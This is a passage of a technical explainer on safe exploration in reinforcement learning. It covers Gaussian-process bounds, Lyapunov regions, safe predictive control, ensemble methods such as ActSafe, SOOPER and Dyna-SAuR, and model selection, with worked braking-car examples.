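The argument assumes that the kernel, $B$ and the function are fixed before the first measurement. In his thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp points out that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays below $B$. But if the learner picks the kernel or $B$ after looking at the data, past noise can influence the choice and the stated probability no longer holds. A wrong kernel or norm bound can also make the intervals too narrow.

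### Growing a certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues use these intervals to expand the region in which an agent may experiment. They define safety using a policy's region of attraction. If the system starts in this set of states, the policy keeps it there and eventually brings it to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. A state is safe to visit if the current policy can bring the system back from it.

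Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. For mechanical systems, the total energy is often a good candidate. If every step under the policy lowers $v$ throughout the set of states with $v(s) \le c$, the system cannot leave that set and must approach the goal. The engineer can therefore check single steps instead of simulating whole trajectories.

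With a learned model, the agent knows the next state only up to a margin. It therefore computes an upper limit on the next value of $v$,

$$u_n(s,a) = v\big(\mu_n(s,a)\big) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a),$$

where the Lipschitz constant $L_v$ is the fastest rate at which $v$ can change with the state. The agent can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid on which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. At each grid point, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

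$$u_n(s,\pi(s)) < v(s) - L_{\Delta}\,\tau.$$

The extra margin $L_\Delta\tau$ covers the states between grid points, and $L_\Delta$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $v$. Suppose $v$ is 0.50 at a grid point, the model predicts that it will be 0.45 after one step, and the grid margin is 0.015. The point passes if the upper limit on the next value is below 0.50 − 0.015 = 0.485. With an uncertainty of 0.03, the upper limit is 0.48 and the point passes. With an uncertainty of 0.04, the upper limit is 0.49 and the point fails.

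In each round, the agent looks for the policy that passes this test on the largest set $v(s) \le c_n$. It then experiments inside this set. It may try any action for which $u_n(s,a) \le c_n$, including actions the policy would never take, because even in the worst case the policy can recover from the next state. Of these state-action pairs, the agent picks the one with the widest interval for the next value of $v$, takes the measurement and refits the model. The new data narrow the intervals, so more grid points pass the test and $c_n$ can grow.

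Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system outside that true region. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also certified everything that an ideal learner could certify if it knew the next value of $v$ to accuracy $\epsilon$ throughout the safe set. The number of measurements required grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

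These proofs need a suitable Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants and an initial policy that is already safe in some small region. The exploration result also assumes that the agent can reach any point in the certified region to measure there. Finding the best policy in each round is intractable, so the practical version improves the policy by gradient descent and then certifies a region for it. That version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the guarantee of full exploration.

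Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright once it leans too far. The prior model assumed too small a mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was stable only near upright. The learned policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

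For this experiment they set $\beta = 2$ because they considered the theoretical value too conservative. They acknowledge that this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states together. The theorem therefore does not cover this experiment, although the experiment does show that the algorithm can work.

### Always keeping a way back

The grid restricts the Lyapunov method to systems with few state variables. With 100 values per variable, the grid needs 10,000 points to cover the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, but it would need $10^{42}$ for a helicopter with a 21-dimensional state.

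In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) check only the path that the agent is about to take. Their method builds on model predictive control, in which the agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. They assume a terminal safe set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ and a backup policy that never violates a constraint if it starts in this set. For a self-driving car, the backup policy could be a simple controller that stabilizes the car near the centre of its lane.

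The agent may leave the safe set as long as it has a plan that certainly leads back. To check this, the planner computes a sequence of ellipsoids $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_T$ that contain the true state at each step with high probability. The first, $R_0$, is just the current state. Each later ellipsoid has to contain every possible successor of every state in the one before. Koller and colleagues approximate the dynamics around the ellipsoid's centre and allow for an error in each component of

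$$\beta\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla h}\,l^2 + L_g\,l.$$

Here $l$ is the largest distance from the centre to a point in the ellipsoid. The term $\beta\sigma$ covers the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. The other terms cover how far the prior model $h$ and its unknown error $g$ can depart from the approximation away from the centre. The constants $L_{\nabla h}$ and $L_g$ limit how fast the gradient of $h$ and the value of $g$ can change.

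At the first step $l$ is zero, but it grows as the ellipsoids grow, and long plans soon become too uncertain to use. The planner slows this growth by including feedback, so that each planned action also corrects deviations from the predicted path. It then solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} J \quad\text{such that}\quad R_1,\dots,R_{T-1} \subset \mathcal{X},\quad R_T \subset \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}},$$

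where $J$ is the objective, $u_t$ are the planned actions and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted states. The actions must also stay within the machine's limits.

In the braking example, the safe set consists of the states in which the car is stopped before the wall. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, and it needs up to 40.8 m to stop if the friction coefficient could be as low as 0.5. So it may drive on for a tenth of a second before braking only if it is at least 42.8 m from the wall.

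When the planner finds no valid plan, for instance because new data have changed the model, the agent follows its last valid plan to the safe set and then switches to the backup policy. Since the agent starts in the safe set, it has a safe way to continue at every step, even if the next search fails. Koller and colleagues prove that the system respects all constraints throughout its operation with probability at least $1-\delta$. Many other predictive controllers only limit the probability of a violation at each step.

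A short plan for returning to safety is too short to judge long-term reward well. Koller and colleagues therefore let the agent plan two trajectories at once. The performance trajectory looks $H$ steps ahead and uses ordinary probabilistic predictions, while the safety trajectory looks $T$ steps ahead and uses the ellipsoids. Both must begin with the same action.

The simpler method of replacing an ordinary planner's proposed action with the nearest safe one can prevent an agent from finding the best safe action. Koller and colleagues give the example of an agent that stands at position 0 on a line and can move one step left, move one step right or stand still. Position −1 has the highest reward but is unsafe, position 1 has a smaller reward, and every other position has none. The planner always proposes a step to the left and the nearest safe action is to stand still, so the agent never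 discovers that it should step right.

### Experiments with predictive control

Koller and colleagues measured how much information the agent collected on the simulated pendulum with return plans of one to five steps. The backup policy supplied 25 initial measurements. With one-step plans, the agent could barely leave the safe set and soon stopped learning anything new. Four-step plans gave the most information over 200 measurements. Five-step plans were too cautious at first because the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large. In his thesis, Berkenkamp expects the longest plans to give the most information eventually and suggests lengthening the horizon as the model improves.

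In another simulation, a cart had to move along a rail from position −2 to 2.6 while balancing a pole. The rail ended at 3.0, so there was little room to overshoot, and the pole was not allowed to hit the floor. The agent began without data and learned over eight episodes of 50 steps. Koller and colleagues repeated each experiment six times and compared their method, with a two-step safety trajectory, against a "cautious" predictive controller that had approximate probability constraints but no plan for returning to a safe state. The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal in the final episode, averaged over successful runs only.

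| Performance horizon $H$ | Cautious controller: failures | Cautious controller: cost | Koller and colleagues: failures | Koller and colleagues: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With a horizon of 5, the cautious controller failed because it did not account for the long-term consequences of its actions. With a horizon of 15, it often found no valid plan and had no backup plan to use instead. The safe method traded performance for reliability and did poorly at short horizons, but at the longest horizon its cost was only about 7% higher.

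Eight episodes and six repetitions make 48 runs per setting. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 48 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Koller and colleagues also set $\beta = 2$ and derived the backup policy from a linear approximation of the true system. A real learner would not have the true system, so the experiments start with the problem of finding a safe backup policy already solved.

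### Optimism and worst-case safety

The Lyapunov method learns the dynamics everywhere it safely can, which avoids overlooking a good policy but wastes data. An agent that explores only to improve at its task needs another reason to try actions with uncertain outcomes.

Without safety constraints, optimism can guide exploration. Berkenkamp's thesis analyses an agent that plans as if, at every step, the most favourable next state within the confidence interval will occur. A policy that looks promising under this assumption either performs well or produces data that correct the model. The thesis proves a bound on regret, the total performance lost while learning compared with the best policy. For common kernels, the bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. However, the bound contains factors raised to the power of the planning horizon,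 so it can be very loose for long tasks.

In a one-step problem from the thesis, an agent that maximized its expected reward without optimism kept repeating the first choice that beat its prior expectation, although a better one existed. An optimistic agent with $\beta = 2$ came close to the best choice after a few trials.

The same optimism about a safety constraint would be dangerous, because the agent would accept any policy that is safe under at least one plausible model and would discover its mistakes through accidents. If friction could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, an optimistic agent driving a car would assume 0.7 and start to brake 29.2 m from the wall.

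Requiring safety under every plausible model prevents this, but it can also keep the agent from ever collecting data that would improve its performance. In a version of Berkenkamp's example adapted to the car, one lane has a known friction of 0.6 and another has a friction somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The car can safely start braking 34.0 m from the wall in the known lane but must allow 40.8 m in the other, so it always picks the known lane. If the other lane's true friction is 0.7, a single slow practice stop could reveal that the car can brake later there. But that stop earns less reward than another run in the known lane, so a car that maximizes reward under worst-case constraints never tries it.

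An agent can also get stuck gathering information. Berkenkamp describes a policy that has the highest predicted reward but is in fact unsafe, although the data do not show this yet. Each run of a safe but mediocre policy yields a little information about it. An agent seeking the high reward may run the mediocre policy forever, because the information per run shrinks but never reaches zero, and ignore a better policy that it already knows to be safe. A safe learner therefore has to accept some low-reward experiments but also recognize when an open question isn't worth pursuing.

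### Exploring on a single trajectory

Many safe exploration methods rely on resets, which return the system to its starting state after each episode. Prajapat and colleagues study an agent that must learn in one continuous run, as a drone in flight would. Their method uses worst-case assumptions to keep the agent safe and optimistic ones to guide how it gathers information.

At each planning step, the agent keeps all dynamics models that lie within its confidence intervals. It looks for a policy that respects the constraints and leads back to a safe set under every one of these models. Under at least one of them, the policy should also visit a state and action where the model's uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_d$. The agent runs the policy, adds the informative measurements to its data and plans again from its current state.

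An agent with an inaccurate model may never reach the uncertain state it was aiming for. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something whether or not it gets there. If the real trajectory stays close to the plan, the agent takes a measurement near that state. If the trajectory departs far enough from the plan, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there.

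The threshold $\epsilon_d$ has to be high enough for this argument to work. If the agent wants every round to yield at least one measurement where the uncertainty is $\epsilon_c$ or more, it must search for states with an uncertainty of

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} L^i.$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible noise, $H$ is the planning horizon, and $L$ and $L_w$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the uncertainty under the policy. The sum measures how much small errors can grow over the plan. With $L = 1.1$ and $H = 20$, it is about 57. If $L_w = 0.5$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.001$, then $\epsilon_d$ is 0.030 without noise and 0.058 with a noise bound of 0.001. Noise also limits how accurate the model can become, since with this bound $\epsilon_d$ cannot fall below 0.029 however small $\epsilon_c$ is.

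Exploration ends when no safe policy leads to a sufficiently uncertain state under any plausible model. This stopping rule prevents endless experiments that yield less and less information. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent reaches this point in finite time and that, with high probability, it violates no constraint before then. The agent can then certify the relevant policies that are safe under the true dynamics with a margin $\epsilon$, though it may need a slightly longer plan.

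A variant of the algorithm maximizes reward and learns the dynamics only as much as it needs to for near-optimal performance. It always has a certified way back to the safe set but doesn't have to return there between experiments. Prajapat and colleagues report that it converged quickly to optimal policies in car racing and in drone navigation with aerodynamic disturbances, without compromising safety.

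The guarantees depend on many assumptions. The designers must know a kernel and an RKHS norm bound for every component of the dynamics, as well as a bound on the noise. The dynamics, policies, rewards and uncertainty estimates must all be Lipschitz continuous. The agent must start in a safe set and be able to steer between the states in it. Other probabilistic models can replace the Gaussian process if they have a comparable error bound, which is hard to prove for neural networks.

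Even with these safeguards, the agent finds only the safe policies that it can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies. Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but every path in between hits it. A car that starts by knowing only how to pass on the left may never learn to pass on the right.

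## How safe are neural network models during learning?

Neural networks can learn dynamics that Gaussian processes model badly, such as those of a walking robot or of a scene viewed through a camera. Gaussian process regression on $n$ measurements requires solving equations with an $n \times n$ matrix. One of the experiments below uses four million measurements, for which that matrix would have 16 trillion entries. Neural networks can easily be trained on that much data, but nobody has proved a useful bound on their errors. Recent methods therefore estimate the errors and base their safety measures on those estimates.

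### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same dynamics separately. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train seven networks, which start from different random weights and learn from different random batches of the data. Network $i$ predicts a normal distribution over the next state with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For a single state variable and $E$ networks, the variance of the combined prediction is

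$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum estimates the randomness of the environment. The right-hand sum measures how much the networks disagree, and it serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, all the networks have to fit the same transitions and end up with nearly the same prediction. Elsewhere, nothing in the data forces them to agree.

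Suppose five networks have learned the car's friction from gentle stops at 5 m/s, and all predict values between 0.67 and 0.69 at that speed. At 20 m/s they predict 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The agent can tell from the standard deviation of 0.07 that it should not rely on the average. The networks might instead all extend the flat trend and predict 0.68 at 20 m/s. They would then not disagree at all, even if the true friction at that speed were 0.5.

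As long as its assumptions hold, the Gaussian process bound guarantees that the error never exceeds $\beta_n\sigma_n(x)$. But if the networks in an ensemble all agree on a wrong answer, $\sigma_n(x)$ is zero, and the interval will be too narrow however large $\beta_n$ is. This may well happen when the networks share the same architecture, training method and data.

Researchers get around this by assuming that the model is calibrated, meaning that it satisfies an error bound like the one for Gaussian processes. For neural networks, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points to recalibration, which adjusts the uncertainty estimates to match the errors on data held back from training. Those data come from states the agent has already visited, so they can't show whether the estimates are right elsewhere.

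Disagreement can still work well in practice. Eisele and colleagues tested it on CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They took five successive models from one training run and compared their predictions with the simulator at 6,561 states in each of two cross-sections of the state space, with 32 actions per state. Wherever the ensemble counted as certain, the one-step prediction error was below 0.01. The model was also accurate over a much larger region than the ensemble marked as certain. However, the two cross-sections cover little of the four-dimensional state space, and an engineer couldn't repeat the check on a real robot without putting it into dangerous states.

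### Three ways to use the estimate

ActSafe, SOOPER and Dyna-SAuR all use ensemble disagreement to keep an agent safe. ActSafe uses it to restrict which policies the agent may run, SOOPER uses it to decide when a trusted policy must take over, and Dyna-SAuR uses it to correct individual actions.

ActSafe works in two phases. In the expansion phase, the agent ignores the task's reward and looks for informative policies. It solves

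$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in Q_n}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{f\in Q_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $Q_n$ is the set of plausible models and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected safety cost of policy $\pi$ under model $f$. The agent is optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about the cost. In the second phase it maximizes reward under the same constraint. Without the expansion phase, it could get stuck like the car that never tries the lane with unknown friction.

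Finding the worst plausible model for every policy takes too much computation, so the practical version of ActSafe plans with the ensemble's ordinary predictions and uses $c(s,a) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$ as the cost of each step. The added term means that it probably overestimates the cost of uncertain actions.

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduce, relies on a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ that the designers already have. For the car, this could be a controller that always brakes as if friction were 0.5. The agent keeps a running total of the safety cost in each episode. Before every action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the episode would cost if it took that action and then handed over to $\hat\pi$. It may act only if

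$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $Q_n$ is the estimate, including a charge for uncertainty. Otherwise $\hat\pi$ takes over.

Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has used up 0.4 after ten steps, and $\gamma = 0.95$. If the estimated remaining cost is 0.8, the discounted total is 0.88 and the agent may go ahead. If uncertainty adds 0.3 to the estimate, the total is 1.06 and the cautious policy takes over.

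SOOPER trains its own policy in simulated runs that end wherever $\hat\pi$ would have to take over. The agent then receives the lowest reward that $\hat\pi$ could plausibly collect from that point on, so it learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely do better. Because a bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration during the task, SOOPER needs no separate expansion phase.

Dyna-SAuR requires designers to specify only failure states, such as a fallen robot, without a cautious policy or a cost budget. Failure can become unavoidable before it occurs. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6 needs 34.0 m to stop, so it will hit a wall 20 m ahead. The agent therefore has to recognize states from which it can still avoid failure, which Eisele and colleagues call viable.

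A learned filter does this by restricting the actions available in each state. If the policy proposes action $\pi(s)$, the filter applies the closest action that satisfies a linear constraint,

$$\arg\min_{a}\|a-\pi(s)\| \quad\text{such that}\quad w^\top a \ge b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ depend on the state. On CartPole the action is a force between −1 and 1. If the pole is tipping to the right, the filter might demand a force of at least 0.5 to the right, and a proposed force of 0.2 then becomes 0.5.

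Dyna-SAuR trains the filter entirely inside the dynamics model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the state is safe and the ensemble is certain. If either condition fails, the simulated run ends with a penalty of 100. A separate, smaller penalty discourages the filter from restricting the agent more than necessary. The agent then collects 40,000 real steps with the filter on, retrains the model on them, and learns a new filter and a new policy. The filter can allow more actions as the region where the ensemble is certain grows.

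Koller and colleagues warned that replacing an action with the nearest safe one can keep a planner from finding better safe actions. Dyna-SAuR reduces this risk by subtracting the size of each correction from the policy's reward. This penalty encourages a policy that keeps proposing forbidden actions to try others.

### What the proofs cover

ActSafe (As et al.) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. It also proves that the agent eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding its safe set. The proof applies to an idealized algorithm that uses a Gaussian process, knows the kernel and norm bound, and starts with at least one safe policy. The number of episodes this algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length. For the 1,000-step episodes in the paper's camera-based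 experiments, that factor alone is $10^{18}$, so the result can't be used to estimate how long learning takes in practice.

In the camera-based version, the set of plausible models contains only the networks in the ensemble. The theorem requires this set to include the true dynamics, but they will almost never exactly match one of a handful of networks. As and colleagues also choose the uncertainty penalty $\lambda$ by hand. Even their Gaussian process experiments use the worst of a limited number of sampled trajectories instead of the worst case over all plausible models.

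Wendl and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for SOOPER. With high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the regret after $N$ episodes by a term proportional to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information capacity that also appears in the Gaussian process bound. The average regret per episode goes to zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, as it does for very smooth kernels. ActSafe has no such bound on performance during learning, because its agent ignores reward throughout the expansion phase.

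These results assume a calibrated model and known limits on how fast the dynamics, costs and uncertainty can change. The cautious policy's expected cost must also be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state. This is hard to satisfy because the learning agent may hand over control in states the cautious policy would never have entered on its own.

The uncertainty charge in the proof is

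$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the maximum cost per step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the charge comes to 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, and the cautious policy would take over almost immediately. The code for SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks, for which nobody has shown that the assumptions hold.

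Dyna-SAuR has no proof of safety during training. Eisele and colleagues prove that the filter's true value $Q$ gives a lower limit on the expected time until the system fails or leaves the certain region. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $Q = 50$, this limit is 138 steps. But the agent only has an estimate of $Q$, which it learns inside a learned model. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to the environment only as far as the model is accurate wherever the ensemble is certain.

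### Violations during training

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, with ten episodes of exploration each. The pendulum was not allowed to exceed an angular speed of 6, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe never broke these limits. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty did break them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe ended up with lower rewards than either.

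The camera-based tests come from Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles, and allow an average cost of 25 per episode. If each collision adds 1 to the cost, a robot can collide 25 times per episode and still comply. ActSafe violated this limit far less than three baselines, including the widely used CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization). It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method with much higher costs. The ActSafe paper plots these costs as curves and doesn't give total counts. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the limit once and collected far more reward than an agent that never explored to gain information.

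Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the cautious policy in a simulator with altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER kept the cost within the budget on all five tasks and matched or beat the reward of every baseline that stayed within the budget. The baselines were two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs and SAILR, which uses advantage-based intervention. Each cost figure was an average over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories could have exceeded the budget.

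Eisele and colleagues counted every failure during training on two tasks. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. In Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR reduced failures at least a hundredfold on both tasks compared with each of three baselines, but they show the Walker failures only on a logarithmic chart, without exact counts.

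These baselines make the hundredfold reduction easier to achieve. PPO-Lagrangian limits failures only on average, DH-RL learns its filter by trial and error in the environment, and Infoprop-Dyna, which earned the highest reward on both tasks, has no safety mechanism. The baselines didn't include ActSafe or SOOPER, so the comparison can't show which of the three recent methods is safest.

All three methods also rely on prior knowledge, and the violation counts don't include any harm done in obtaining it.

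| Method | Proven guarantee | Model in the largest tests | Starting knowledge | Reported safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | Expected cost within budget, with a Gaussian process | Ensemble of networks | 200,000 steps without safety penalties | Far fewer violations than baselines |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Expected cost within budget, with a calibrated model and a safe prior policy | Ensemble of networks | A cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data | Average cost within budget on all five tasks |
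| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | None for training | Ensemble of seven networks | 30,000 steps (CartPole) or 4 million (Walker) without safety constraints | At most one failure per run on CartPole |

The baselines received comparable head starts, so the comparisons are fair in that respect. But a figure of one failure per run covers only the period after the agent has learned a good deal. Keeping a network with random initial weights safe is impractical without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues.

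### Learning from data that others provide

A safer way to get that knowledge is to have people, or a controller that engineers already trust, collect the data. The agent then learns its first model without taking risks itself.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, took this approach with ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). A neural network learns the dynamics from existing data and generates imagined behaviour. People judge whether that behaviour is good or unsafe, and their answers are used to train reward models. The algorithm picks behaviour that is likely to be informative, such as behaviour that the reward models disagree about or give a very low predicted reward. The agent can therefore learn that people object to a dangerous action without taking it.

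Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors steered an agent safely through a simulated 3D world, and the dynamics model was trained on their recordings to predict images. The agent then used the contractors' feedback on imagined behaviour to learn to collect objects. It behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning.

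Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) proposed Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification, in which an ensemble learns the dynamics from recordings of a safe controller. Whenever the learning agent proposes an action, a planner checks whether the predicted trajectories, with a margin for error around them, stay within the constraints, and corrects the action if they don't. Gronauer and colleagues report significantly fewer constraint violations than with comparable reinforcement learning methods. The approach resembles Koller and colleagues' predictive controller, but uses an ensemble instead of a Gaussian process with a proven error bound.

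Recordings of safe behavior lack the information the agent most needs. A careful driver never brakes too late, so the recordings don't show how the car behaves in a late stop. In ReQueST, people can judge only what the model generates. If the recordings contain no falls, the model might show the agent gliding past the edge of a cliff without falling, and a person would see nothing to object to.

Recordings from a controller can leave the dynamics ambiguous even in the states they cover. Suppose a system follows $s' = As + Ba$, and the controller always chooses $a = -s$. Every recorded transition then satisfies $s' = (A-B)s$, so the data determine only the difference between $A$ and $B$, however many transitions are recorded. If the state halves at each step, both $A = 1$, $B = 0.5$ and $A = 1.5$, $B = 1$ fit perfectly. With the controller off, the state stays constant under the first pair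 but grows by 50% per step under the second.

Varying the actions solves this problem but sacrifices some safety. To collect the initial data for Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues added noise to a stabilizing controller and replaced every second action with a random one. They needed 30,000 steps on CartPole, which has one action variable, and 4 million on Walker, which has six. The filter has to evaluate whole ranges of actions in every state, so the data must cover many combinations of motor commands. From these data, Dyna-SAuR learned a walking gait that was not in them.

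### From simulation to hardware

Of the three methods, only SOOPER has published results from a real machine. Wendl and colleagues trained it on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The agent then learned from real driving, despite delays in the controls and tracking cameras. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy.

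This is good evidence that an ensemble can be useful outside a simulator, but five repetitions provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all five had met the constraint, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% per run. The car was also small and its obstacles were tyres, so a mistake would have done little damage.

SOOPER's safety on hardware also depends on how well the designers know the gap between simulator and reality. Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.65 and the designers believe this is accurate to within 0.1. The cautious policy is then designed for a coefficient of 0.55 and brakes 37.1 m from the wall. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the car hits the wall at 6 m/s even when it follows the cautious policy.

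To imitate the gap between a simulator and a real robot, As and colleagues let ActSafe explore one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor or the damping of the floor. ActSafe stayed safe more reliably with its pessimistic constraints and log-barrier optimizer than without them. But the two simulations differed in one known respect, whereas a real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once.

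Collecting data is also harder on a real robot than in simulation. At 60 steps per second, the 4 million initial steps for Walker would take a real robot 18.5 hours, half of them with random commands to its motors. Training one filter for Walker then takes about seven hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the robot has to wait for a new one after every 40,000 steps. A simulated robot that falls starts the next episode upright, while a real one may need repairs. SOOPER and ActSafe also learn in episodes that begin with a reset, and Wendl and colleagues consider learning from one continuous run without resets an open problem.

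## Why can the model not be chosen before the data arrive?

The methods described so far fix the model class before the agent takes its first step, whether as a kernel with a norm bound or as an ensemble of seven networks. Designers usually make this choice by model selection. They compare several model classes, or several values of hyperparameters such as a network's size and learning rate, and keep whichever predicts best. The comparison is reliable only if the test data resemble the situations where the agent will use the model. An agent that learns online doesn't have such data at the start, and the model it picks affects which data it collects next.

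### Ordinary model selection

An engineer with a fixed data set can choose a model by splitting the data at random into two parts, fitting every candidate to the larger part, and keeping the one with the lowest average loss on the smaller, held-out part. This guards against overfitting because a model that has only memorized its training examples does badly on the held-out ones.

Statistical theory supports this method. Suppose there are $K$ candidates and $m$ held-out examples, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the held-out loss of every candidate then lies within

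$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its expected loss on new examples. With 20 candidates, 10,000 held-out examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this margin is 0.02, so the winner's expected loss is at most 0.04 above that of the best candidate. Trying 2,000 candidates instead would only widen the margin to 0.025.

The formula assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. This is often roughly true in supervised learning. Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez (2021), in *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization*, point out that engineers can tune hyperparameters separately from learning in this setting, because the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the hyperparameters influence which states the agent visits, so changing them also changes the data.

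### Two friction models with the same fit

Consider two models of the braking car. In model A, the friction coefficient is 0.7 at every speed. In model B, it is 0.7 up to 10 m/s and then falls by 0.02 for each additional m/s, reaching 0.5 at 20 m/s. When friction $\mu(v)$ depends on speed, the stopping distance from speed $v_0$ is

$$\int_0^{v_0} \frac{v}{g\,\mu(v)}\,dv.$$

| Initial speed | Stopping distance, model A | Stopping distance, model B |
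|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.3 m | 7.3 m |
| 12 m/s | 10.5 m | 10.6 m |
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 17.2 m |
| 20 m/s | 29.2 m | 33.5 m |

If the car has only practised below 10 m/s, both models fit its records exactly and tie on held-out data, however many records the engineer holds out. Most engineers would then choose A because it is simpler.

Now the car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and starts to brake 31 m away. Model A predicts that it will stop 1.8 m short of the wall, while model B predicts that it will hit the wall at 5.9 m/s. The outcome will show which model is correct, but if it is B, the agent finds out by crashing.

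A safer test is to brake from 15 m/s at the same distance from the wall. The car then stops in time under both models, and their predicted stopping distances differ by 0.8 m. But an agent that has already chosen A has no reason to run this test.

### How online data undermine the comparison

Held-out data come from policies that the agent has already run, so the margin of 0.02 may not hold in the states that a new policy visits. Holding out only the most recent data helps a little, but the selected model is then used to produce another policy, which may visit different states.

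The agent's choice of model can also keep it from collecting the data that would expose an error. Suppose a third model wrongly predicts a friction coefficient of 0.1 above 15 m/s. The planner then keeps the car below that speed, where the model is accurate, so the held-out loss stays low. The agent may never discover that its model is too pessimistic.

Lee, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that a wrong model class may treat different states as the same, so that a suboptimal policy looks good under the model. They add that some high-reward states may be reachable only through particular sequences of actions that the agent doesn't know at first. Data that lack those sequences can't show that a model class is wrong about those states.

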